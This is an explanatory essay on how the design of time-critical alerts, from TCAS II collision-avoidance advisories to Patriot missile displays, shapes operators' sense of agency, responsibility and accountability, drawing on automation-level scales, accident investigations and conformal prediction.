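# How Alert Design Affects Operators' Ownership of Decisions Under Time Pressure

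## Forms of alert and what it means to own a decision

An alert is a signal that calls an operator's attention to a developing problem and often indicates what to do. Pilots, air traffic controllers and people who oversee drones work with alerts that leave them seconds or a few minutes to act. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) observe in *Give Me a Choice* that most research on such support has aimed to make decisions faster and more accurate. An alert's design can also affect decision ownership, meaning operators' sense of having made a decision themselves and their readiness to answer for it.

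Suppose a pilot is flying due east, on heading 090, and another aircraft is closing from the right at the same height. If neither turns, they will collide in about forty seconds. A designer could present this to the pilot in at least five ways.

The simplest display only describes the threat: the other aircraft's position, height and track, with a countdown to the closest approach. The pilot works out what to do. Another display adds a compass arc with a red band from 060 to 120 degrees, covering every heading that would bring the two aircraft too close. The pilot may turn to any heading outside the band. This is suggestive guidance, which marks a range of actions as safe or unsafe and leaves the choice open. A display could also list three manoeuvres in order of preference, such as a right turn to 130, a climb of 1,000 feet and a left turn to 050. Directive guidance gives a single instruction,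 such as a voice calling "Climb". The resolution advisory of an airborne collision avoidance system is an example. Alternatively, a message can announce that the autopilot will begin a climb in five seconds, and the pilot can press a button to stop it.

The aircraft may well fly the same climb under all five designs. What differs is how much of the deciding the pilot did.

### Levels of automation

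In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed the scale that researchers still use to sort such designs. They were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles and wanted to counter the then-common idea that a system was either automated or not. Their ten levels run from a computer that gives no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

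Only the lower and middle parts of the scale matter for alerts. At level 2 the computer offers every alternative, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. From level 4 up there is only one option, and the levels differ in who must act. If the computer suggests a climb, the pilot flies it at level 4. At level 5 the computer flies it once the pilot approves, and at level 6 the computer flies it unless the pilot objects within a limited time. If the pilot freezes or is busy on the radio, the aircraft therefore climbs at level 6 but not at level 5.

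| What the pilot sees | Nearest level | Options that reach the pilot | Who selects | Who starts the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the threat | 1 | None listed | Pilot | Pilot |
| Band of unsafe headings | 2, loosely | Every heading, sorted into safe and unsafe | Pilot | Pilot |
| Three ranked manoeuvres | 3 | Three | Pilot | Pilot |
| One instruction | 4 | One | Computer, unless the pilot refuses | Pilot |
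| Automatic manoeuvre with veto | 6 | One | Computer | Computer, unless the pilot cancels |

Rating the threat description at level 1, "no assistance", understates the automation involved, because the computer has already tracked the other aircraft and projected its path. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. A system can be highly automated in one function and not in another. The threat description has a high level of automation for the first two functions and the lowest level for selection. The band of unsafe headings does more analysis, since it works out the consequences of each turn, but it doesn't select an action either.

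Cockpit warnings fall at more than one of these levels. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), a paper on executive coaching that uses the scale, puts the spoken "pull up!" of a ground proximity warning at level 4. It puts automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes control if the pilot does not, at level 7, where the computer acts and then informs the human.

The scale has drawn plenty of criticism. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table filled three pages and set out separately who requests the options, who gets them, who selects, who approves and who starts the action. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole missions and teams. Sheridan was surprised at how seriously people took it, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later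 book on the field, adds that the 1978 scale was never meant as guidance for designers. This wider use does little harm for a conflict alert with forty seconds to run, because the situation is close to a single decisive step.

Johnson and colleagues also object that whoever gathers the options can filter them, which bears directly on ownership. They question whether handing over a list is really a lower level of automation than selecting from it if the operator has no other way of knowing what was possible. A pilot looking at the red band can see every heading, whereas a pilot given three ranked manoeuvres makes the final choice only from those the computer listed.

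*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) replaces the single line with two separate dimensions, the amount of automation and the amount of human control, so a design can score high on both. The heading band, for example, relies on a lot of computation but leaves the choice of turn entirely to the pilot. The single-line scale is still in use. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) used it to sort 36 papers on data-analysis systems and placed 20 of them at the level where the computer offers a few options.

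### Recommendation and restriction

The usual wording of Level 3, in which the computer "narrows the selection down to a few", does not make clear whether the operator may still choose an option left off the list. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) presents a version of the scale for aviation readers in which the computer prioritises the alternatives at this level, which suggests that the rest stay available.

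A recommendation is advice that the operator can reject in favour of another action, whereas a restriction makes other actions impossible to select. For example, a pilot who hears the recommendation "Climb" can still turn right. If the flight computer accepted only a climb command, the pilot could only climb or do nothing, even though the display might show the same words as it would for a recommendation.

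Laboratory studies tend to use restrictions, probably because they are easier to control. In the drone study by Faas and colleagues, people watched a simulated drone run into trouble and then had up to seven seconds to pick an action. Every participant saw six actions but, depending on the group, could select one, two, four or all six of them, with any others greyed out. The abstract describes the AI as "recommending" the selectable actions, although participants could choose no others. A participant in the one-action group who disagreed with the AI could only let the time run out, which the researchers scored as a wrong answer.

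Similarly, no one in the keyboard experiments on choice received advice and turned it down. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, Barlas and Obhi (2013) told participants before each block of trials whether they could choose from one, three or seven keys, and discarded any trial in which someone pressed a key that wasn't allowed. In *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding*, Barlas and Kopp (2018) had people either press a key they were told to press or choose freely among two, three or four.

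Such results are weak evidence about advisory systems, although the word "recommending" suggests that they apply. An operator who considers a suggestion and accepts it has exercised some judgement, while an operator with only one active button has not, so a restriction may well reduce perceived autonomy more than a recommendation would. But a recommendation can become close to a restriction when there is no time to think of an alternative, or when an employer punishes pilots who ignore it. How much the two differ in a given cockpit depends on the time available and the rules as well as the display.

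### Four parts of decision ownership

Ownership of a decision covers at least four things, and researchers measure them in quite different ways.

**Sense of agency** is the feeling of causing an action and, through it, an outcome. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, give typical questions, such as how much control a person felt over an object on the screen, rated from 1 to 7. They warn that participants who notice that an experiment has several conditions tend to rate each one differently, even when they feel much the same control throughout. Barlas and Obhi add that people may answer to make a good impression, and that introspection is limited.

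Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure, intentional binding. When people cause something on purpose, the gap between their action and its effect seems shorter to them than it is. In the original procedure a participant watches a clock hand that sweeps round in about two and a half seconds, and reports where the hand stood when something happened. There are four stages:

1. The participant presses a key at a moment of their own choosing, nothing follows, and they report when they pressed.
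2. A tone sounds by itself, and they report when they heard it.
3. They press the key, a tone follows a quarter of a second later, and they report the time of the press.
4. They press the key, the tone follows as before, and they report the time of the tone.

The first two stages measure a person's usual timing errors. Subtracting those errors from the reports in the last two stages shows how much closer together the press and the tone seemed to the person.

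Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues (2012), in *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems*, reproduce the figures from the experiment by Haggard and collaborators that established the effect. The tone actually came 250 milliseconds after the press. When people pressed voluntarily, they perceived the press as 15 milliseconds later than in the baseline and the tone as 46 milliseconds earlier, so the perceived interval shrank to 250 − 15 − 46 = 189 milliseconds. When the experimenters instead used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the finger twitch involuntarily, the press seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the perceived interval stretched to 308 milliseconds. The physical events were nearly the same in both cases, but people had meant to move only in the first.

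The method leaves less room for flattering answers because it doesn't ask people how much control they felt. But the measurements are noisy, and only averages over many trials mean much (Barlas and Obhi ran ten blocks of thirty), so binding cannot show how a pilot felt about one particular decision. Early studies also found that the effect faded as the interval between action and result grew, which would be a problem in aircraft, where the result of a control input may take seconds to appear. Berberian and colleagues review later studies that asked people to estimate the interval directly and found binding over intervals of up to four seconds. Berberian's group has also measured binding in a flight simulator with varying amounts of autopilot assistance.

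Researchers also disagree about what binding measures. Some experiments suggest that it occurs when people believe one event caused the other, and that intention is not enough without that belief. If so, a short perceived interval might show only that the pilot knew the controls had moved the aircraft, which a pilot obeying an instruction knows too. Binding does not require a choice between actions. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* notes that Haggard's participants had only one key to press, and suggests that it is enough to hold an intended action in mind and choose when to carry it out. An alert with a deadline also limits the pilot's choice of when to act.

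Wen and colleagues report that binding and ratings agree in some studies and diverge in others. One likely reason is that they measure different things. *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, a paper on intentional action, distinguishes a low-level feeling of agency, which may never reach awareness, from a considered judgement about who caused what. Binding probably reflects the feeling more closely, while ratings more closely reflect the judgement.

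**Perceived autonomy** is the feeling of having been free to make one's own choice, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Faas and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with two statements on a seven-point scale. The first was about being able to decide independently how to prevent crashes. The second, scored in reverse, was about being so restricted by the available actions that one could hardly decide for oneself. Agreeing with the second is close to saying that most of the buttons were grey, so a participant in the one-action group who agreed with it may have been accurately describing the screen as much as reporting a feeling.

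**Felt responsibility** is the operator's judgement of how morally responsible they are for an outcome. Measuring it requires an outcome, and researchers usually want a bad one. In the drone study, no action could succeed in the tenth and last scenario, so that every participant would experience at least one crash before answering questions about responsibility. The answers therefore concern a failure nobody could have prevented, and they may be a poor guide to how responsible people feel for an avoidable mistake or for a drone they saved.

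**Accountability** means that an employer, regulator or court requires someone to explain a decision and bear its consequences. Researchers have to establish it from rules, contracts and investigators' findings, because a questionnaire given to the operator cannot. Sheridan notes that when hardware fails, the fault is usually detectable, and blame can go to the automation or to those who designed, installed or maintained it. More often, he writes, the situation is unclear because of odd weather or traffic, software that its makers had not designed for exactly what occurred, or a slight misunderstanding about what the automation was doing. He wanted developers to have clear guidelines on who holds authority and who holds responsibility.

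A person can have one of these parts of ownership without the others. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes a member of a firing squad in which one rifle, by convention, holds a blank. The man knows whether he pulled the trigger, so his sense of agency over the shot is intact. But he can doubt that his bullet killed the prisoner, and that doubt may weaken his felt responsibility for the death. A pilot who obeys a "Climb" alert and strikes a third aircraft could end up in a similar position, certain of having pulled back on the controls but unsure who was responsible for the collision. A court might hold the pilot accountable whether or not the pilot felt responsible.

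### Three views of good alert design

People who design and study alerts disagree about which form serves an operator best. Some hold that an alert should give one clear instruction when only seconds remain. Others would offer several workable actions, so that the operator who must answer for the decision also makes it. A third view is that the system should provide continuous support, keeping the operator informed throughout the task instead of recommending an action at the moment of decision.

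## The case for one clear instruction

The most developed case for directive guidance comes from airborne collision avoidance. The standard equipment on airliners is TCAS II, the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System. At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a manual from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol. TCAS II works independently of air traffic control and acts only when other means have failed to keep two aircraft apart. The people who build and regulate it argue that by then the pilot has only seconds left and would spend them weighing alternatives. Two pilots choosing separately might also make the same manoeuvre, for example by both climbing.

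### How TCAS II arrives at an instruction

TCAS II sends a radio signal about once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically. It uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, altitude and approximate bearing. According to the introduction to version 7.1 by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the computer divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the closest approach. For example, two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 8 ÷ 960 × 3,600 = 30 seconds. A similar calculation gives the time until they reach the same altitude. The system normally issues an alert when both times fall below set limits, and it uses fixed minimum distances to detect aircraft that are converging slowly.

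The limits are longer at higher altitudes. The last column below subtracts the five seconds within which the designers expect a pilot to start responding.

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Time left after a five-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 10 s |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 30 s | 20 s | 15 s |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 s | 25 s | 20 s |
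| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 s | 30 s | 25 s |
| Above 20,000 ft | 48 s | 35 s | 30 s |

A sudden manoeuvre by either aircraft can leave less time than this.

The traffic advisory is a purely descriptive alert. A voice announces "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber on the traffic display. The pilots should look for the aircraft and get ready, but Eurocontrol tells them not to manoeuvre yet, because the aircraft are often still properly separated and a manoeuvre could create a conflict. For roughly ten to fifteen seconds, the crew knows about the threat but is not allowed to manoeuvre in response.

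If the threat persists, the computer selects a resolution advisory, starting with the direction. It projects the other aircraft's path to the closest approach, then projects its own aircraft climbing and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The climb and descent projections assume that the pilot starts within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of g. The computer normally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but it avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude) without doing so. It then picks the least disruptive manoeuvre that achieves this separation. The pilot hears "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend" and sees a vertical speed scale with a red zone to avoid and a green zone to fly. Within the green zone, the pilot can vary the rate slightly but not the direction.

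The calculation assumes a five-second response, so a slower one reduces the separation. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at 35,000 feet on a collision course and only one of them manoeuvres. Its advisory comes 35 seconds before they would collide. A pilot who reacts in five seconds takes about three more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and will have climbed about 710 feet when the aircraft pass, compared with a target of 600 feet at that altitude. Ten more seconds of thought would reduce the gap by 250 feet, to about 460. At 8,000 feet, where the warning is 25 seconds, the same delay would reduce the gap from about 460 feet to 210, compared with a target of 350.

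TCAS II can recover some of the loss because it recalculates every second. If the separation looks insufficient, it can strengthen the advisory to "Increase climb", which calls for 2,500 feet per minute. It can also reverse direction, replacing an instruction to descend with "Climb, climb NOW". Pilots have two and a half seconds to respond to either. If both aircraft are equipped but one crew is not complying, version 7.1 reverses the advisories only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first one, to give the crew time to obey it. At least four seconds must also remain before the closest approach, since a later reversal would have little chance of working.

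When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the computers coordinate. The first to select a climb transmits a message that restricts the other to descents. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. Two pilots relying on sight have no equivalent way to coordinate. Because the systems coordinate, regulators are strictest about pilots who manoeuvre opposite to an advisory. In a letter on the subject, ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, cites its guidance that such a manoeuvre may reduce separation, particularly when the two systems have coordinated their advisories. TCAS I, a simpler system used on some smaller airliners in the United States, gives only traffic advisories, leaves the direction of any manoeuvre to the pilot, and cannot coordinate with TCAS II.

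The coordination argument applies to only a minority of the encounters Eurocontrol monitored. Both aircraft received a resolution advisory in 16 percent of cases, and only one did in 80 percent. Often the first aircraft responds promptly, so the second never needs an instruction.

Poor sensor data can also make it hard to offer more options. The bearing of another aircraft on the TCAS II traffic display can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, and some aircraft may not appear. Showing a band of unsafe headings, as in the earlier example of two converging aircraft, would require better data. But this is a limit of one system's sensors, so it supports few conclusions about directive guidance in general. ACAS Xu, a newer system for unmanned aircraft, uses more modern surveillance and can advise turns.

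### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo flight and a Tupolev 154 passenger flight were converging at about 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both had version 7.0 of TCAS II. One crew followed its advisory, the other did not, and the aircraft collided. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), is the official account.

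A lapse in air traffic control had let the Tupolev and the Boeing come into conflict, and the Zurich controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. They were already following that instruction when TCAS II instructed them to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. In the BFU's reconstruction of the last minute, one member of the Tupolev crew pointed out, "It says climb". Another said, "He is guiding us down", evidently meaning the controller, and the Tupolev kept descending.

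The Boeing crew obeyed their advisory and descended too. Thirteen seconds before the collision, according to the BFU's timeline, they radioed Zurich to report a "TCAS descent". Five seconds later, TCAS II issued an advisory for the Tupolev crew to increase their climb. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller did not know about either advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev crew never told Zurich about their advisory, and that only the Boeing crew escaped criticism.

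The plainest case for a single instruction is that if both crews had obeyed TCAS II, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. But the Tupolev crew had two clear instructions, one from a computer and one from a person, and spent part of their last half-minute deciding which to obey. They were not rejecting a clear instruction in favour of their own plan. Directive guidance saves deliberation only if the crew already knows which instruction takes priority.

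Something similar had happened over Japan seventeen months earlier. The crew of a Boeing 747 followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their advisory to climb, while the crew of a DC-10 followed an advisory to descend. Both crews saw the danger late and swerved, which injured 100 people on the Boeing. The pilots' own judgement prevented a collision, but the Boeing crew had helped create the danger by not following their advisory.

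The rules now put the collision-avoidance advisory ahead of the controller's instruction. Eurocontrol's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter issued four months after Überlingen, told pilots to follow the advisory, fly it as accurately as possible and notify the controller as soon as they could. According to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, an account on a pilot's website, pilots trained in the United States already put the advisory first, and ICAO now agrees. The British version of the current rule, CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict".

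Engineers also changed the equipment. Version 7.0 could not reverse an advisory when two aircraft were converging in altitude and stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically, as can happen when both descend together. In the five years after Überlingen, analysts found eight more occurrences of this weakness in European airspace and judged, according to FlightGlobal, that only chance had prevented collisions. Version 7.1 detects the pattern and sends the reversal to the crew that is following its advisory, presumably because that crew is more likely to obey a new instruction.

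### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

An alert can give a single instruction and still be unclear. In many encounters, an aircraft is climbing or descending towards a level next to another aircraft's, and the pilot only needs to reduce the vertical speed. In version 6.04a of TCAS II, the announcement was "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent". Version 7.0 replaced both with "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The instruments showed whether to reduce the vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute, but the announcement no longer specified a reduction.

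Some pilots adjusted the wrong way. In *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts*, Learmount describes an Airbus A319 pilot who was climbing to 26,000 feet, heard the message and climbed much faster, which led to a near-collision. A study of French airspace identified 15 opposite responses during 2004 and 2005. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports as many as 23 incorrect responses a year in Europe. The message accounted for nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). As an interim remedy, EASA (2009), the European Union's aviation safety agency, told crews always to check the display and follow it. That was sensible, but it meant pilots had to interpret an alert that was designed to tell them directly what to do.

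In version 7.1 the message became "Level off, level off", which always calls for a vertical speed of zero. This is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the encounter requires. The FAA describes it as an exception to the principle of choosing the least disruptive advisory, made so that nobody could mistake the intention. Levelling off is also something pilots do on every flight. The change addressed a second problem, in which some pilots who had correctly slowed their climb or descent still flew through the level the controller had assigned and set off an advisory in another aircraft.

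The counts of wrong responses are good evidence that the old wording misled some crews, but weaker evidence that the new wording fixed the problem, because the counts predate that change.

The old wording was harder to interpret but gave pilots no more freedom. The display showed the same vertical speed limit whether or not a pilot had understood the spoken alert, so a pilot who puzzled over "adjust" was working out what the instruction meant rather than choosing what to do. An alert's wording can therefore become more directive without taking any real decision away from the operator.

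### Compliance and automatic flying

The TCAS II logic reduced the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about twenty in modelling for a study of its successor. Eurocontrol cautions that this figure is theoretical and says the pilots' response is the most important single factor in the system's performance.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied radar recordings from core European airspace and concluded that pilots often did not fly advisories correctly. In Eurocontrol's figures for 1,184 events over twelve months, pilots responded correctly to only 38 percent of the advisories that lasted eight seconds or more. The other 62 percent were not necessarily refusals, since climbing too slowly or much too steeply is also an incorrect response. Europe has required version 7.1 since December 2015, so the old "adjust" wording probably explains little of the shortfall.

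Eurocontrol reports that pilots ignore an advisory or do the opposite mainly because they misinterpret the display or the voice, give priority to a controller, or manoeuvre on their own judgement or on sight of the other aircraft. Pilots have some reason to doubt advisories. In over two-thirds of European cases, the aircraft still had the required separation when the advisory came. Most advisories occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. The crew knows it is about to level off, but TCAS II has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it calculates as if the climb or descent will continue. Eurocontrol responds that pilots cannot tell a needless advisory from a necessary one at the time, and that only later analysis of the data can do so reliably.

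Compliance may depend on more than clarity. Before version 7.0, TCAS II sometimes issued a climb advisory to a descending crew, or a descend advisory to a climbing one, and the FAA says that pilots did not follow most of these advisories. The designers changed the logic so that, when two equipped aircraft converge from well apart, the first advisory only limits their vertical speed, which matches the crews' likely intention to level off. The old advisories were clear, so the pilots' resistance suggests that they accept a directive more readily when it fits what they already meant to do.

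Airbus goes further by letting the autopilot fly the advisory. If the function is available and the autopilot is on, the pilot can either leave the autopilot engaged and check that the vertical speed reaches the green zone, or fly by hand with guidance on the instruments. The manoeuvre starts within three to five seconds, and Eurocontrol describes its performance as, by design, equal to or better than manual flying. All A350s and A380s have the function. In September 2021, 33 percent of A330s and 31 percent of the A320 family were operating with it enabled. Those shares have probably risen, because Airbus has fitted it to every new A330 since 2012 and every new A320-family aircraft since 2017. With the autopilot engaged, the aircraft manoeuvres unless the pilot intervenes, which puts the design near level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

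A companion function is designed to make the instruction unnecessary. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, so that many levelling-off encounters never lead to a resolution advisory.

ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS II, should also give pilots fewer instructions that they might doubt. Europe approved it in March 2025. In European validation studies, it reduced the number of advisories by about 60 percent. Its safety benefit over TCAS II was between 16 and 24 percent when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47 percent when one pilot did not. As of April 2025, Airbus's automatic function was not yet available for ACAS Xa.

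### The pilot as executor

This leaves the pilot with little to decide. TCAS II detects the threat and selects the direction of the manoeuvre, and on some aircraft the autopilot then flies it. Critics can fairly object that the pilot now only carries out the system's decision but must still answer for the result.

A defender of the system can reply that pilots keep the authority to refuse. They must follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence. The FAA also lets crews decline if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused the alert and can assure separation. Eurocontrol makes no such exception, noting that pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or at one that is about to follow an advisory of its own.

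Whatever wider legal authority the pilot in command holds, this authority lets the pilot decline an advisory but not fly the opposite way. The controls would still accept the opposite manoeuvre, but a pilot who obeys the rules cannot choose it.

Refusing an advisory also makes the decision more plainly the pilot's own than obeying it does. According to the FAA, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". A crew that responds is following a procedure, as the Boeing crew did at Überlingen.

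Another reply is that pilots made the decision earlier, when they learned the procedure in training and accepted it. CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* traces several problems from the introduction of these systems to deficient crew training, which led ICAO to develop training guidance. A pilot who understands why the rule exists and has practised it is doing more than obeying. It is harder to say whether a commitment made months earlier can make a five-second reaction the pilot's own, and radar recordings cannot show this. Nor do all pilots fully accept the procedure in training. Some of the incorrect responses are probably just clumsy flying, but others come from crews who trusted the controller or their own eyes over the advisory.

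## The case for offering several options

In December 2025 two pilots' associations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and IFALPA, published a joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They wrote that an AI system should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". On this view, a system should narrow the options but leave the operator a real choice.

African Pilot (2026) paraphrased the demand as "options, not directives", but the word "directives" does not appear in the paper. The difference matters for a voice that calls "Climb", which is a directive but not quite a fixed outcome if the pilot can refuse it. The plural "options" still seems to exclude a single call like this, although the associations give no minimum number.

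Under the proposal, the pilot controls "which option is chosen, if any" and starts any action, so the list recommends options without restricting the pilot to them. Pilots should also be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them. Systems based on machine learning should leave pilots "room for maneuver- and decision-making", according to a separate passage.

The associations' main reason is accountability. If a pilot shares a decision with an AI system, it may be unclear who is liable, and the associations fear that people would then try to avoid liability instead of seeking the best outcome. They argue that as long as pilots answer for the result, pilots need matching control, understanding and authority. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what an operator saw, which would help settle who decided what.

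This is a statement of principle by organisations with an interest in pilots' authority, and they cite no experiments. ECA's *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety* makes a similar case and describes the pilot as an independent decision-maker. Neither association explains how many options a pilot could compare in the 15 to 35 seconds that TCAS II allows, and the joint paper does not ask for changes to TCAS II.

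European regulators have not settled the matter. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, had not responded to public comments as of September 2026. Developers are already building tools that help crews compare options, such as FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in an EASA competition, which also helps crews identify uncertainty.

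### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the interface of a system that can harm people may become a "moral buffer", which lets users distance themselves ethically from their actions. Supporters of offering several options can draw on this argument.

Cummings begins her argument with the distance between operators and the people their actions affect. Operators who act through a screen do not see those people, and some missiles can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away. She cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By her account, 70 percent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 percent when the victim was in another place and out of contact. She adds that screens and thermal sights create emotional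 as well as physical distance.

Cummings then argues that users can come to see the computer as a legitimate authority, or even as an agent with a will of its own. This is more likely when a system acts without giving much feedback. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. She also cites interviews with 29 computer science students, who tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

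Once users see the computer this way, they can hand responsibility to it. Cummings's example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it to be one source of advice for doctors. But because its recommendations have been consistently accurate, overworked staff might begin to follow them by default, and a doctor could then say that the computer decided to end life support. Cummings also notes that people feel less responsible for a task they share with a group, and suggests that the computer may become another member of the group.

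None of these premises depends on how many options an alert offers. A drone operator is just as far from the target whether the screen lists one action or five. The distance premise also fits airline pilots poorly, since they are aboard the aircraft they are trying to save. The premises about authority and responsibility concern automation in general.

Cummings comes closest to addressing the number of options when she discusses automation bias, which flight-simulation experiments have measured. She describes users who accept a computer's solution and stop looking for evidence against it. She favours lower levels of automation because they keep operators engaged in the decision.

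Cummings's argument supports offering a list of options only if people who have compared alternatives find it harder to say that the computer decided. That is plausible, but she did not test it, and a user could still say, "I only picked from what the computer gave me."

### The Patriot shootings

Cummings illustrates the danger with two military cases. In one, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to her account, which relies on secondary sources, the crew believed the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work that out themselves. Offering the crew more options would not have supplied this missing information.

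The other case is closer to alert design. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings writes that the operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. That would put the system near level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

According to the British Ministry of Defence's official summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot system classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic query to identify the track and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and then launched a missile themselves. Cummings's figure of ten seconds may be right for the F/A-18 or for another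 way of operating the system, but it does not match the official account of the Tornado.

Official findings do support her concern about trust in automation. The British investigators reported that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and listed this as a contributory factor. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the American defence secretary, described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and called for more operator oversight and control. Years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

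But the British investigators did not list a lack of options among their eight contributory factors. Those factors included overly broad criteria for classifying a track as a missile and a fault in the Tornado's identification equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. Caplin (2004), the minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

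Even the sequence of events is somewhat uncertain. Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, thought the British summary implied that the battery's data recorder had been off. If so, he told The Register (*Patriot missile*, 2004), there is no reliable information about what the operators saw or how they responded. The Defense Science Board also found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

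The F/A-18 case suggests that involving more people is not enough. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile.

A longer list of actions probably would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew could already have held their fire, and the British investigators judged that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But the crew lacked a reason to wait. A screen showing "anti-radiation missile, or aircraft with failed identification" might have given them one. Designers of such a display need a way to decide when a second possibility is likely enough to show.

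### How a system can choose what to list

Showing the top three candidates every time is the simplest method, but it adds two distractions when one candidate is almost certain and leaves out two when five are plausible. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces a longer list when the classifier is less certain. In its common "split" form, designers calibrate the list on cases not used to train the classifier.

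Suppose a classifier sorts radar tracks into aircraft, anti-radiation missiles and ballistic missiles, and gives each possibility a probability. The designers take nine tracks whose true identities they know. For each track, they subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true identity from 1, so a high score means that the classifier did badly. In order, the nine invented scores are:

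0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90

The designers want the list to include the true identity at least 80 percent of the time. With *n* calibration cases and a tolerated error rate of α, they take the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70. For each new track, the list includes every identity with a score of 0.70 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.30.

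| New track | Aircraft | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.03 | Anti-radiation missile |
| B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | Anti-radiation missile or aircraft |
| C | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.31 | All three |

The guarantee assumes that the new track arises under the same conditions as the other nine. If it does, and all ten scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the score for the new track's true identity is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. In the lowest eight positions, the score does not exceed the threshold, so the true identity is on the list. The probability that the list includes the true identity is therefore at least 8 in 10, however accurate the classifier is, though a worse classifier usually produces longer lists.

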